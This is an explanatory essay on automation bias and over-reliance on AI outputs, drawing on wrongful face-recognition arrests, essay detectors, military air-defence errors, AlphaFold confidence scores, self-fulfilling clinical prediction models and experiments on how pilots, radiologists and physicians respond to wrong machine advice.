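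Suppose a witness would pick the culprit 60% of the time if he were in the lineup, and would pick an ordinary innocent suspect one time in six, by chance. Her choice of a suspect then multiplies the odds of his guilt by 0.6 ÷ (1/6) = 3.6, and the probability rises from the 4.7% in the example above to about 15%. If the suspect looks so much like the culprit that she would pick him half the time even if he were innocent, her choice multiplies the odds by only 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and the probability rises to about 5.6%.

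The ACLU counts 15 publicly known U.S. cases in which police wrongly arrested someone after a false face match. In more than half, a witness had picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) adds that in many known cases the witness's choice seems to have been the only evidence. These cases can't show how often face searches lead to wrongful arrests, because nobody knows how many others never came to light.

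The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office allegedly jailed a North Carolina man for nearly three months after a false facial recognition match. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) blames police for treating candidate matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of as leads. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a face search followed by a photo lineup.

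A federal court in Kentucky has taken a similar position. A detective there allegedly relied on face recognition alone to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a cheque fraudster, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a judge allowed his lawsuit to proceed. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. Even this wording overstates what the software can do, since comparing faces cannot establish that anyone committed a crime.

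### Essays, aircraft and accounts

Universities face a similar problem with software that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a student's essay. Turnitin's detector reports the share of a document's text that it classifies as AI-written. A teacher who sees "60%" may read it as a 60% chance that the student cheated, and a misconduct panel that receives only the figure may do the same.

Vanderbilt University switched this detector off in 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and calculated that a 1% false-positive rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. The share of flags that are wrong depends on how many students use AI. If 5% of the papers were AI-written and the detector caught 80% of those, it would flag 3,000 papers correctly and about 710 wrongly. A flag would then be much better evidence than a match in the face search, but nearly one in five flagged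 papers would still belong to an innocent student.

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system labels each object on its radar with an identity such as "friend" or "hostile". It bases the label on the object's position, speed and electronic emissions, and on its answer to an electronic query that friendly aircraft can recognise. In 2003, during the Iraq war, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents in which three people died (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that required a person to approve each engagement, and operators gave that approval, treating an inference from a few signals as an identification of the enemy.

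Patriot crews may have very little time to decide, whereas police had eight months between the email about Dillon and the arrest. Kahn and colleagues also blame the Army's procedures, under which automatic operation was the default and crews trained through rote drills.

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job but favours human judgement, which does not guarantee the right decision either. In 1988 Aegis correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew of the USS *Vincennes* reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

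People can also treat a record as proof when it was not derived from a probability. Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The software, which was not AI, produced account balances. The Post Office took shortfalls in those balances as evidence of theft, although a software fault should have seemed more likely than theft by hundreds of branch managers.

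### Confidence scores that stay attached

Biologists who use predicted protein structures receive the uncertainty along with the prediction. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's software for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, gives each amino acid in the protein a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the amino acid's predicted position relative to its neighbours would agree with an experiment. The public AlphaFold database colours each structure by score, from dark blue above 90 to orange below 50. The downloadable file also contains the scores, so a colleague who receives it gets them even if the sender never looked at them.

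Specialists have built these scores into their work. Crystallographers often start from a predicted structure when interpreting their X-ray data, and a widely used program for preparing these structures by default removes amino acids that score below 70. Other researchers treat long stretches below 50 as a sign that part of the protein has no fixed shape. These practices show that the scores are useful, but they don't show what share of users pay attention to them.

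Users can still misread a score they can see. The older file format had no column for confidence, so AlphaFold's developers used the one that normally holds the B-factor, where a high number means a less certain position. Viewing software that expects B-factors can therefore colour the best-predicted parts as if they were the worst. The score also measures only local confidence, so two halves of a protein may each score above 90 when their position relative to each other is little better than a guess. AlphaFold provides a separate plot of confidence in relative positions, which users who look only at the colours will miss.

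### Predictions that make themselves come true

Dillon could show that the match was wrong because he was somewhere else. A prediction is harder to prove wrong if people acted on it and thereby changed the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It trains a model on past patients to predict who will survive for six months, and reserves radiotherapy for those most likely to. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so the hospital is now treating the wrong patients.

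Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours:

| | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors when everyone gets treatment | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Survivors when only slow-growing tumours get treatment | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Developers often judge such a model by its discrimination, which is how well it ranks the patients who survive above those who die. The usual measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. With only two groups, it is

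AUC = ½ × (share of survivors with slow-growing tumours + share of deaths with fast-growing tumours)

The model's balanced accuracy was ½ × (60/100 + 60/100) = 0.60 before the hospital used it and ½ × (60/80 + 80/120) ≈ 0.71 afterwards. The model appears to have become more accurate because twenty more patients died within six months.

A calibration check would detect a change, because the model predicted 40% survival for the patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But the hospital could easily conclude that the model's predictions had been too high, and retrain it on the new records. The retrained model would predict 20%, which would be perfectly calibrated and would make radiotherapy for these patients seem even less worthwhile.

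van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to decide on treatment, then it has made no difference to outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. Their proofs assume a simple setting with two groups of patients, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. In that setting, a rising AUC is a sign of harm if the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only those with good prospects. If the hospital used to treat no one and now treats those with good prospects, the same rise is a sign of benefit.

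A tool's purpose can also change after it is developed. In Medical Brief's *AI algorithms in diagnosis could harm patients* (2025), the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison imagines a hospital that uses a model that predicts recovery after knee replacement to find patients who would benefit from intensive rehabilitation. Rehabilitation is expensive, so the hospital reserves it for patients with the best predicted recovery. Patients labelled "poor predicted recovery" get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover more slowly.

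Retraining can make the effect stronger. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. Doctors offer it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. For a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, the model predicts 9%. The doctors withhold ECMO, and the patient dies. After several years of such decisions, developers retrain the model on the new records, and it predicts 0% for such patients. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the records contain no such patients who received it.

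If a model warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall and doctors prevent the fall, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. The more often this happens, the less accurate the model may seem, and a hospital that judges it only by accuracy might stop using it even if its warnings save lives.

Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. therefore favour trials that randomly assign some hospitals or clinical teams to use the model and compare their patients' outcomes with other patients' outcomes. Such trials are slow and expensive. As a partial alternative, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests retraining the model with less weight on outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. To do this, the hospital has to record which predictions its doctors saw and what treatment they withheld as a result.

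## Why people believe machine outputs

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people accept machine outputs, and have also found many situations in which people refuse to. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that engineers can make a system reliable but cannot program people's trust in it. Users infer how trustworthy a system is from whatever cues they have, some of which have little to do with its accuracy.

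### The machine heuristic

Knowing that a source is a machine can itself lead people to trust it. In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) had 160 people make airline reservations through either a machine agent or a human one. People were more likely to give their credit card details to the machine. Those who already believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy disclosed more to the machine than those who didn't, but the two groups disclosed similar amounts to the human agent. If the believers were more open in general, they would have told the human more too.

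The experiment was small and concerned whether a machine will keep a secret, so it only indirectly supports the idea that people think machines are more accurate. Yang and Sundar (2024), in a paper also titled *Machine heuristic*, developed a questionnaire to measure the belief more generally. They collected descriptions of machines from 270 people, tested survey items based on them with another 448, and confirmed the structure with 411 more. This produced a seven-item scale and six groups of labels that people attach to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Because "rigid" and "superfluous" are negative, the heuristic seems to include more than admiration. The scale can show who holds the belief, but not whether the belief makes them accept wrong outputs.

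People also have ideas about how machines reach decisions. In *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, English, Denison and Friedman (2022) asked 2,664 people across six experiments to predict verdicts in simple court cases. In one, a bus had run over a woman's dog, and the evidence against the Blue Bus Company was either a witness who was right 85% of the time or the fact that the company ran 85% of local buses. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the likelihood of a conviction at 5.30 for a computer judge, 4.61 for a human judge and 4.36 for themselves.

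People seem to expect a computer to reach a verdict on less evidence than a person would need. Anyone who believes this has a reason to trust a computer's verdict less, particularly one like the "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case. But predicting a verdict is different from believing it, and the experiments don't show whether people do trust such verdicts less.

### Tasks that seem objective

People don't apply the machine heuristic equally to every task. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with over 56,000 participants, in which people relied on algorithms more for tasks that seemed to depend on measurable facts. In one experiment with online advertisements, 2.1% of people clicked on an ad for dating advice from a human and 0.5% on one for dating advice from an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%.

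Dating and finance differ in many ways besides objectivity, so another experiment kept the task the same and changed its description. Participants predicted a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that they depend on feelings and intuition. On the study's measure of reliance, the first group scored 0.41 and the second 0.22. The scores were much closer, at 0.40 and 0.36, among people who had also read that algorithms can create art and recognise emotions. This suggests that beliefs about a machine's mental abilities matter too.

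Castelo and colleagues also found that people thought algorithms' film and dating recommendations were more reliable after reading that quantitative analysis helps with such choices. They suggest that companies use this framing to encourage adoption. It works whether or not the company can validly measure what it claims to quantify. If a dating site described compatibility as a matter of data, its users would probably rely on its scores more, even if the scores were no better at predicting who would get on.

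### Precise numbers

A figure such as "tumour cells 35%" seems to reflect more knowledge than "about a third". This inference is reasonable when the figure comes from a person, because someone who gives an exact figure has often counted or looked it up. But developers can make software display any number of digits, regardless of how accurate its estimate is.

The closest experimental evidence is about confidence scores, not the number of digits. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, write that users often trust an AI's judgement more when it comes with a high confidence rating, even if it is inaccurate. They argue that a system's confidence needs to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, which good calibration alone does not guarantee.

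Users can be right to pay attention to an AI's confidence score. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI's help, and well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. A poorly calibrated score is dangerous because it looks the same on the screen as a well-calibrated one.

### Effort and self-doubt

Someone with no special faith in machines may still accept an output because checking it isn't worth the trouble. If a check can only find errors and not introduce them, it pays when

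e × d × L > c

where e is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check would catch the error, L is the cost of missing it and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a programmer thinks that AI-written code has a 5% chance of a bug that would take ten hours to repair later, and expects to catch 60% of such bugs by reading the code. Reading it is worth up to 0.05 × 0.6 × 10 hours, or 18 minutes. If she expects to catch only 20% of them, it is worth only 6 minutes.

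Self-doubt can thus make a user less likely to check an output, just as a more demanding check can. Skipping the check is reasonable if her estimates are right, but it is over-reliance if she has underestimated how often the AI is wrong or how much damage an error would do. Everett and colleagues report that people are more likely to trust AI when a task leaves them little mental capacity, which is also when checking is hardest. They add that motives matter too. For example, people are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust if they benefit from it.

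Earlier research on human advisers, reviewed in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), found that people ask for less advice when they are confident in their own ability and more when they are confident in the adviser. An experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, separates these two kinds of confidence. Participants forecast how well business students had done relative to their classmates, and chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Some were paid for forecasts within 5 percentiles of the truth, and others for forecasts within 20, which is much easier. The second group was more confident in its own forecasts (3.20 on a five-point scale, against 2.67 under the stricter payment rules) and less likely to choose the model, even though its confidence in the model was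 about the same.

Doubting one's own ability can be a sign of good judgement. In *Knowing (not) to know*, experts made repeated predictions and could hand any of them to an AI. Those who first saw explanations of how the AI made its predictions became better at judging their own performance, so they handed over more predictions.

Disagreement from a machine may also create doubt. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld tested this in an experiment with 440 people, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes the experiment. Each participant had a short conversation with another player, decided how much money to give them, and predicted how much the other player had given in return. The participant then saw an estimate presented as an AI's, which the researchers had set above or below the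 participant's own, and made a final prediction.

Participants' confidence fell after they received the advice, and it fell further among those who rejected the advice. A person can therefore keep their answer, which most measures of reliance would count as independence, and still become less sure of it. Among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The experiment had no comparison group without advice, so part of the fall in confidence may come from answering the same question twice.

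### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

If people simply believed machines, they would follow an algorithm's advice more than a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found this repeatedly. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, read that either an algorithm or a group of earlier participants had estimated 163 pounds, and guessed again. He weighed 164. The advice was identical and only its stated source differed. Two further experiments used the same design for other tasks:

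| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether one stranger would be attracted to another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Both groups saw equally precise numbers, so precision can't explain the difference. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give the human advice more weight.

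The researchers probably had Dietvorst and colleagues' work in mind. In that paper's five studies, participants forecast either business students' performance or how US states ranked for airline passengers. In four of the studies, some participants first saw how a model performed in practice rounds. The model forecast more accurately than people in every study, and people made nearly twice as much error as the model when forecasting the airline rankings. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, and this was generally true even of those who had seen it outperform the human.

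People also judged the model and the human forecaster by different standards. In the first study, people who had seen neither forecaster's results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, while those who had seen the model's results rated it at 2.49. The human's forecasts were worse than the model's, but seeing them significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested this.

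The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues measured reactions before people had seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst and colleagues measured reactions afterwards. Dietvorst and colleagues' inexperienced participants favoured the model or were roughly indifferent. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people and no practice rounds, 88% preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, and 66% preferred it to their own. The drop suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is overconfidence in oneself.

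Unrealistic expectations may explain both the initial enthusiasm and the later rejection. In the largest airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked 6 correctly. Someone who treats a forecast as an instrument reading will be impressed at first, then disappointed by errors that any forecast would contain. This can't be the whole explanation, because seeing the model perform reduced the share who chose it from 63% to 55% even among people who still thought it was more likely than they were to be exactly right.

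Expertise also matters. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from the algorithm. The groups also differed in age and sex, so expertise may not explain all of the difference.

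### What decides between them

The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes a more general rule. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues combined 163 studies with over 82,000 reactions to AI in 93 contexts. They found that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task *and* that the task doesn't require attention to individual circumstances. Fraud detection meets both conditions, but medical diagnosis often fails the second because patients feel that a machine will overlook what is unusual about them.

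The rule fits many results, but it comes from a pattern across studies rather than an experiment. MIT Sloan explains that coders rated each context for how capable AI seemed and how much the task called for a personal approach. Contexts with different ratings also differ in stakes, familiarity and many other respects, which could also explain the results.

Romantic attraction looks like an exception, since it seems highly personal and Logg and colleagues' participants still preferred the algorithm. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* cites a possible explanation from Castelo and colleagues, that those participants were judging on behalf of strangers, whereas studies that find aversion often ask people to decide for themselves. The alternatives also differed, because Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with other members of the public, while people choosing a dating adviser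 may have pictured an expert.

Other reviews also link perceived ability to acceptance and trust. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, includes capability among the characteristics that affect acceptance of AI. Everett and colleagues cite another meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI examined, though more strongly for algorithms and automated vehicles than for robots and chatbots. They also note that trust falls especially fast when a system fails at something people consider easy. A trivial error may therefore damage a system's reputation more than an error on a hard case, even if the hard case is more relevant to deciding whether to use the system.

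### When deference is rational

Believing a machine is often correct. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. If a system is more accurate than its user, it is also right more often when exactly one of them is right. Cases where both are right cancel out, so

P(system right, user wrong) − P(user right, system wrong) = P(system right) − P(user right)

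This holds however much their errors overlap.

Suppose a physician and a diagnostic system work through the same 100 cases. The system is right in 80 and the physician in 60, and their errors are unrelated. Only the system is right in about 32 cases, and only the physician is right in about 12. A physician who knew nothing else about the cases would therefore get about 20 more diagnoses right by always switching to the system's answer. Refusing to switch would be under-reliance, though it might look like healthy scepticism.

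For numerical estimates, the equivalent question is how far to move. If the errors are unrelated and neither side is consistently too high or too low, the best weight of advice is

w = user's error variance ÷ (user's error variance + adviser's error variance)

With an equally good adviser, w is 0.5. An average of 314 people's guesses has only 1/314 of one person's error variance, so w is 314/315, or almost 1. Logg and colleagues gave 671 people advice that came either from one earlier participant or from an algorithm based on 314 of them. The average weight was 0.24 for the single person and 0.34 for the algorithm. People preferred the algorithm and still gave it much too little weight. (The calculation is too generous to the algorithm if all 314 guessers made the same mistake, since averaging wouldn't remove it.)

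None of this justifies ignoring evidence that the system lacks. Suppose a test detects 80% of infections and gives a negative result for 60% of uninfected patients. A positive result doubles the odds of infection, because it is twice as likely in an infected patient (80%) as in an uninfected one (40%). If the physician thought infection was 50% likely before the test, a positive result raises the probability to 67%. If the patient has just told her something that makes infection only 5% likely, a positive result raises it to about 10%, and she should still doubt that the patient is infected. Dillon's facial scar and the distance to his home were also evidence that the face search did not use.

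A system can also be much less accurate on some types of case than on average. One that is right in 80% of all cases might be right in only half of the cases of a rare type that makes up a tenth of the total. A specialist who gets 70% of those rare cases right should trust her own judgement on them and follow the system elsewhere. To do that, she has to recognise the rare type, which she can't do if she accepts every output without looking at the case.

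### How physicians weighed an AI against a familiar test

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which Danish doctors could apply this reasoning. The 372 primary care physicians came from about a fifth of the country's clinics. Each read six descriptions of hypothetical patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated again. The result came either from a dipstick, a common urine test, or from an AI tool that predicted infection from the patient's medical history and dipstick result. The researchers stated the same accuracy for both, matching the infection test described above, so a physician who accepted those figures should have responded to both in the same way.

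On average, physicians' beliefs moved 41% less in response to the AI tool than to the dipstick. Much of the difference came from physicians who largely ignored their result, changing their estimate by less than three percentage points in at least four of the six cases. Of the physicians with the AI tool, 34.1% did this, compared with 6.7% of those with the dipstick. These physicians gave an AI prediction less weight than a test with the same stated accuracy, which is the opposite error from treating an estimate as a measurement.

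The physicians who ignored the AI were no older and no less familiar with generative AI than the rest, and their prescribing records were no worse. They tended to work in clinics that used less technology. In written comments, they were more likely to express general distrust or complain that they couldn't see how the tool worked, while physicians who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data it drew on. Ignoring the tool may have been reasonable, since they had years of experience with dipsticks and knew about the AI's accuracy only from the survey.

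The physicians who did use the AI responded fully to its positive results but too weakly to its negative ones. A negative result from either the dipstick or the AI is stronger evidence than a positive one, since it cuts the odds of infection to a third, while a positive result only doubles them. Starting from 50%, the correct estimates are 25% after a negative result and 67% after a positive one. The dipstick group came close to this, but Huang and colleagues' figures for the whole AI group imply about 35% and 65%, as if the two results were equally informative. Huang and colleagues suggest that medical training teaches doctors to use a negative dipstick to rule out infection, and that doctors have no such rule for an AI.

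When a result pointed against infection, physicians were 38% less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription if the result came from the AI.

In a second stage, the physicians saw the AI's result and the dipstick result together for three more patients. Some read that the AI had already used the dipstick result, so the dipstick result added little or nothing. Others read that the two results were independent. Correct reasoning would have moved the first group's estimates 7.3 percentage points less than the second group's, but the two groups' estimates moved by almost the same amount. Physicians in the first group had counted the dipstick twice, and a positive dipstick made them more likely to prescribe antibiotics even though the AI's result already reflected it.

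## How professionals respond when the machine is wrong

The Danish experiment measured how far physicians moved towards an AI's result, whether or not the result was right. To study how professionals respond to wrong outputs, researchers usually make a system fail when the user has enough other information to notice. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began doing this with flight simulations in the 1990s, and medical researchers have since adapted the approach.

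### Cockpit simulations

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed one button when a gauge went into its red zone, and another when the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers told this group that the gauges and the map were always right but the aid could be wrong. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction for another six.

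Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (65%), even though the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students thought the aid could be wrong, and on average they estimated its accuracy at about 82%, when it was 94%. But commission errors were more common among students who thought the aid made them more accurate and let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map.

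The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. They gave about 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked, but about 2.3 fewer on the events it missed and 3.9 fewer on the false instructions.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found no significant difference in omission or commission errors between people working alone and people working in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference either. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors.

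Results from professional pilots matter more than those from students, who have little at stake in a laboratory. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine-fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Some pilots in this line of research also remembered seeing confirming signs that the simulator had never displayed, which the researchers called "phantom memory".

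The pilots knew the right rule but didn't apply it, so ignorance can't explain the error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would reduce errors. Doing so had no significant effect, although pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors.

### Wrong suggestions in medical imaging

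In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published what has become the best-known clinical test. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

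| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at all levels of experience read mammograms about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the more experienced radiologists did much better, but even the most experienced misread more than half of those mammograms.

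The gap between the columns may combine harm from the AI's wrong suggestions with help from its correct ones. The radiologists never rated the images without suggestions, so the two effects can't be separated. If a radiologist working alone would have rated 65% of all the images correctly, then a fall from 80% with correct suggestions to 20% with wrong ones combines a gain of 15 points with a loss of 45.

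*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists using the real mistakes of a commercial product. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. When they saw these false alarms, inexperienced readers rated scans unremarkable 23.3% of the time, down from 63.3%. The very experienced readers' ratings did not change.

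With so few readers, the second result is weak evidence that experience gives full protection. It may differ from the mammography study's result because a mark on a scan directs the reader to one spot, where an expert can see a normal vessel. A suggested BI-RADS rating gives the reader no single spot to check, and choosing between neighbouring ratings is partly a matter of judgement.

Professionals who change an answer after seeing an AI's output may be deferring to it, or they may have noticed something they had missed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they revised their assessments of mammograms. When they changed a rating, some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and a similar share said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed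 only their confidence in a rating, the main reason was trust in the AI, so they may have become surer without seeing anything new.

### How often professionals abandon a correct answer

The clearest figures on professionals abandoning their own answers come from a study of knee scans. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 MRI scans for a torn ligament twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, in random order. The AI was a working system, and the screen showed how accurate it had been on earlier scans with similar outputs. Before the clinicians started, the researchers showed them examples of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely.

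The AI raised clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but in 132 of 8,000 readings (1.7%), a clinician who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. This error could occur only when the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right alone, which was about 7% of readings, and it occurred in about a quarter of those. It accounted for 45.5% of all the errors clinicians made with the AI's help.

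Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the AI. In another 0.8% of readings, clinicians were wrong when reading alone but right in the AI round, even though the AI was wrong, so they evidently gave different answers to the same scan on different days. Counting changes in both directions, accuracy on the scans that the AI got wrong fell from about 77% to 67%, a much smaller drop than the mammography figures would suggest.

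The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and none thought the AI had misled them. One said, "The mistakes of the AI are obvious." A clinician who believes this has no reason to check more carefully, and asking clinicians whether they over-rely on a system will not reveal whether they do.

Clinicians using the AI were almost always right when its output was near 0 or 1, but over part of the middle range they did worse with it than without it. The researchers calculated that hiding the AI's diagnosis in the range where it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because they used the same readings to choose the range and to test the idea.

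The 7% rate that Rosbach and colleagues report for pathologists is a share of all 560 AI-assisted estimates, the same kind of denominator as the 1.7% for knee scans. When professionals crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The AI reduced the average error in percentage points, but on balance these changes made the decision about sequencing worse.

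Rosbach and colleagues gave the professionals a ten-second countdown on half of the images. These harmful changes occurred at a rate of 19 in 280 both with and without the countdown, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without it. Professionals with more experience relied less on the AI. Having the AI raised average confidence from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale, and people moved further towards its figure on estimates they felt surer about.

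### AI labels that patients' outcomes contradicted

Participants in the imaging studies had to judge each wrong output from the case in front of them. Learning the outcome of every case should make a faulty system much easier to catch. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians recruited through an online survey platform.

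Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with a rare disease called Lyndsay syndrome. The drug was still in development, and the instructions said nobody had yet proved that it worked. They also said an AI had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After all 60, the physician rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

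The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the correct rating for both groups was 70 − 20 = 50. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug did nothing and the correct rating was 0.

| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
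|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The labels changed who got the drug. In the first experiment, physicians withheld an effective treatment from nearly half of the patients labeled "low", who would have benefited just as much as the others. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover but only 14 of the 30 "low" ones, so the label led to about five fewer recoveries.

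It also produced misleading evidence that the AI was right. The "high" patients did better because they got more of the drug, but a physician who noticed only which group did better would conclude that the AI had been right. The radiotherapy model described earlier seemed to be confirmed in a similar way. Here, however, the physicians had seen enough to discover the mistake, because the recovery rate among patients who received the drug was the same in both groups.

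### Why physicians missed that the drug did nothing

In the second experiment the two groups recovered equally often, so a difference in total recoveries can't have misled anyone. The mistake there was about the drug itself. To find out whether a drug works, a physician has to compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. At the average treatment rates, a typical physician would have seen roughly these numbers:

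| | "High" sensitivity | "Low" sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, recovered | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Drug, did not recover | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| No drug, recovered | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| No drug, did not recover | 2.0 | 5.7 |

In each column, 70% of patients recover whether or not they take the drug. But the most common case in the "high" column is a patient who takes the drug and recovers. Someone who counts these apparent successes and pays little attention to untreated patients will think that the drug works, and that it works better for the "high" group. Psychologists call this a causal illusion. It is strongest when both treatment and recovery are frequent, which is why Vinas and colleagues set the recovery rate at 70%.

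The physicians' ratings fit this account. Physicians who gave the drug to more patients in a group tended to rate it as more effective for that group, with a correlation of 0.23 for "high" patients and 0.57 for "low" ones. The causation could also run the other way, since a physician who comes to believe in a drug will presumably prescribe it more.

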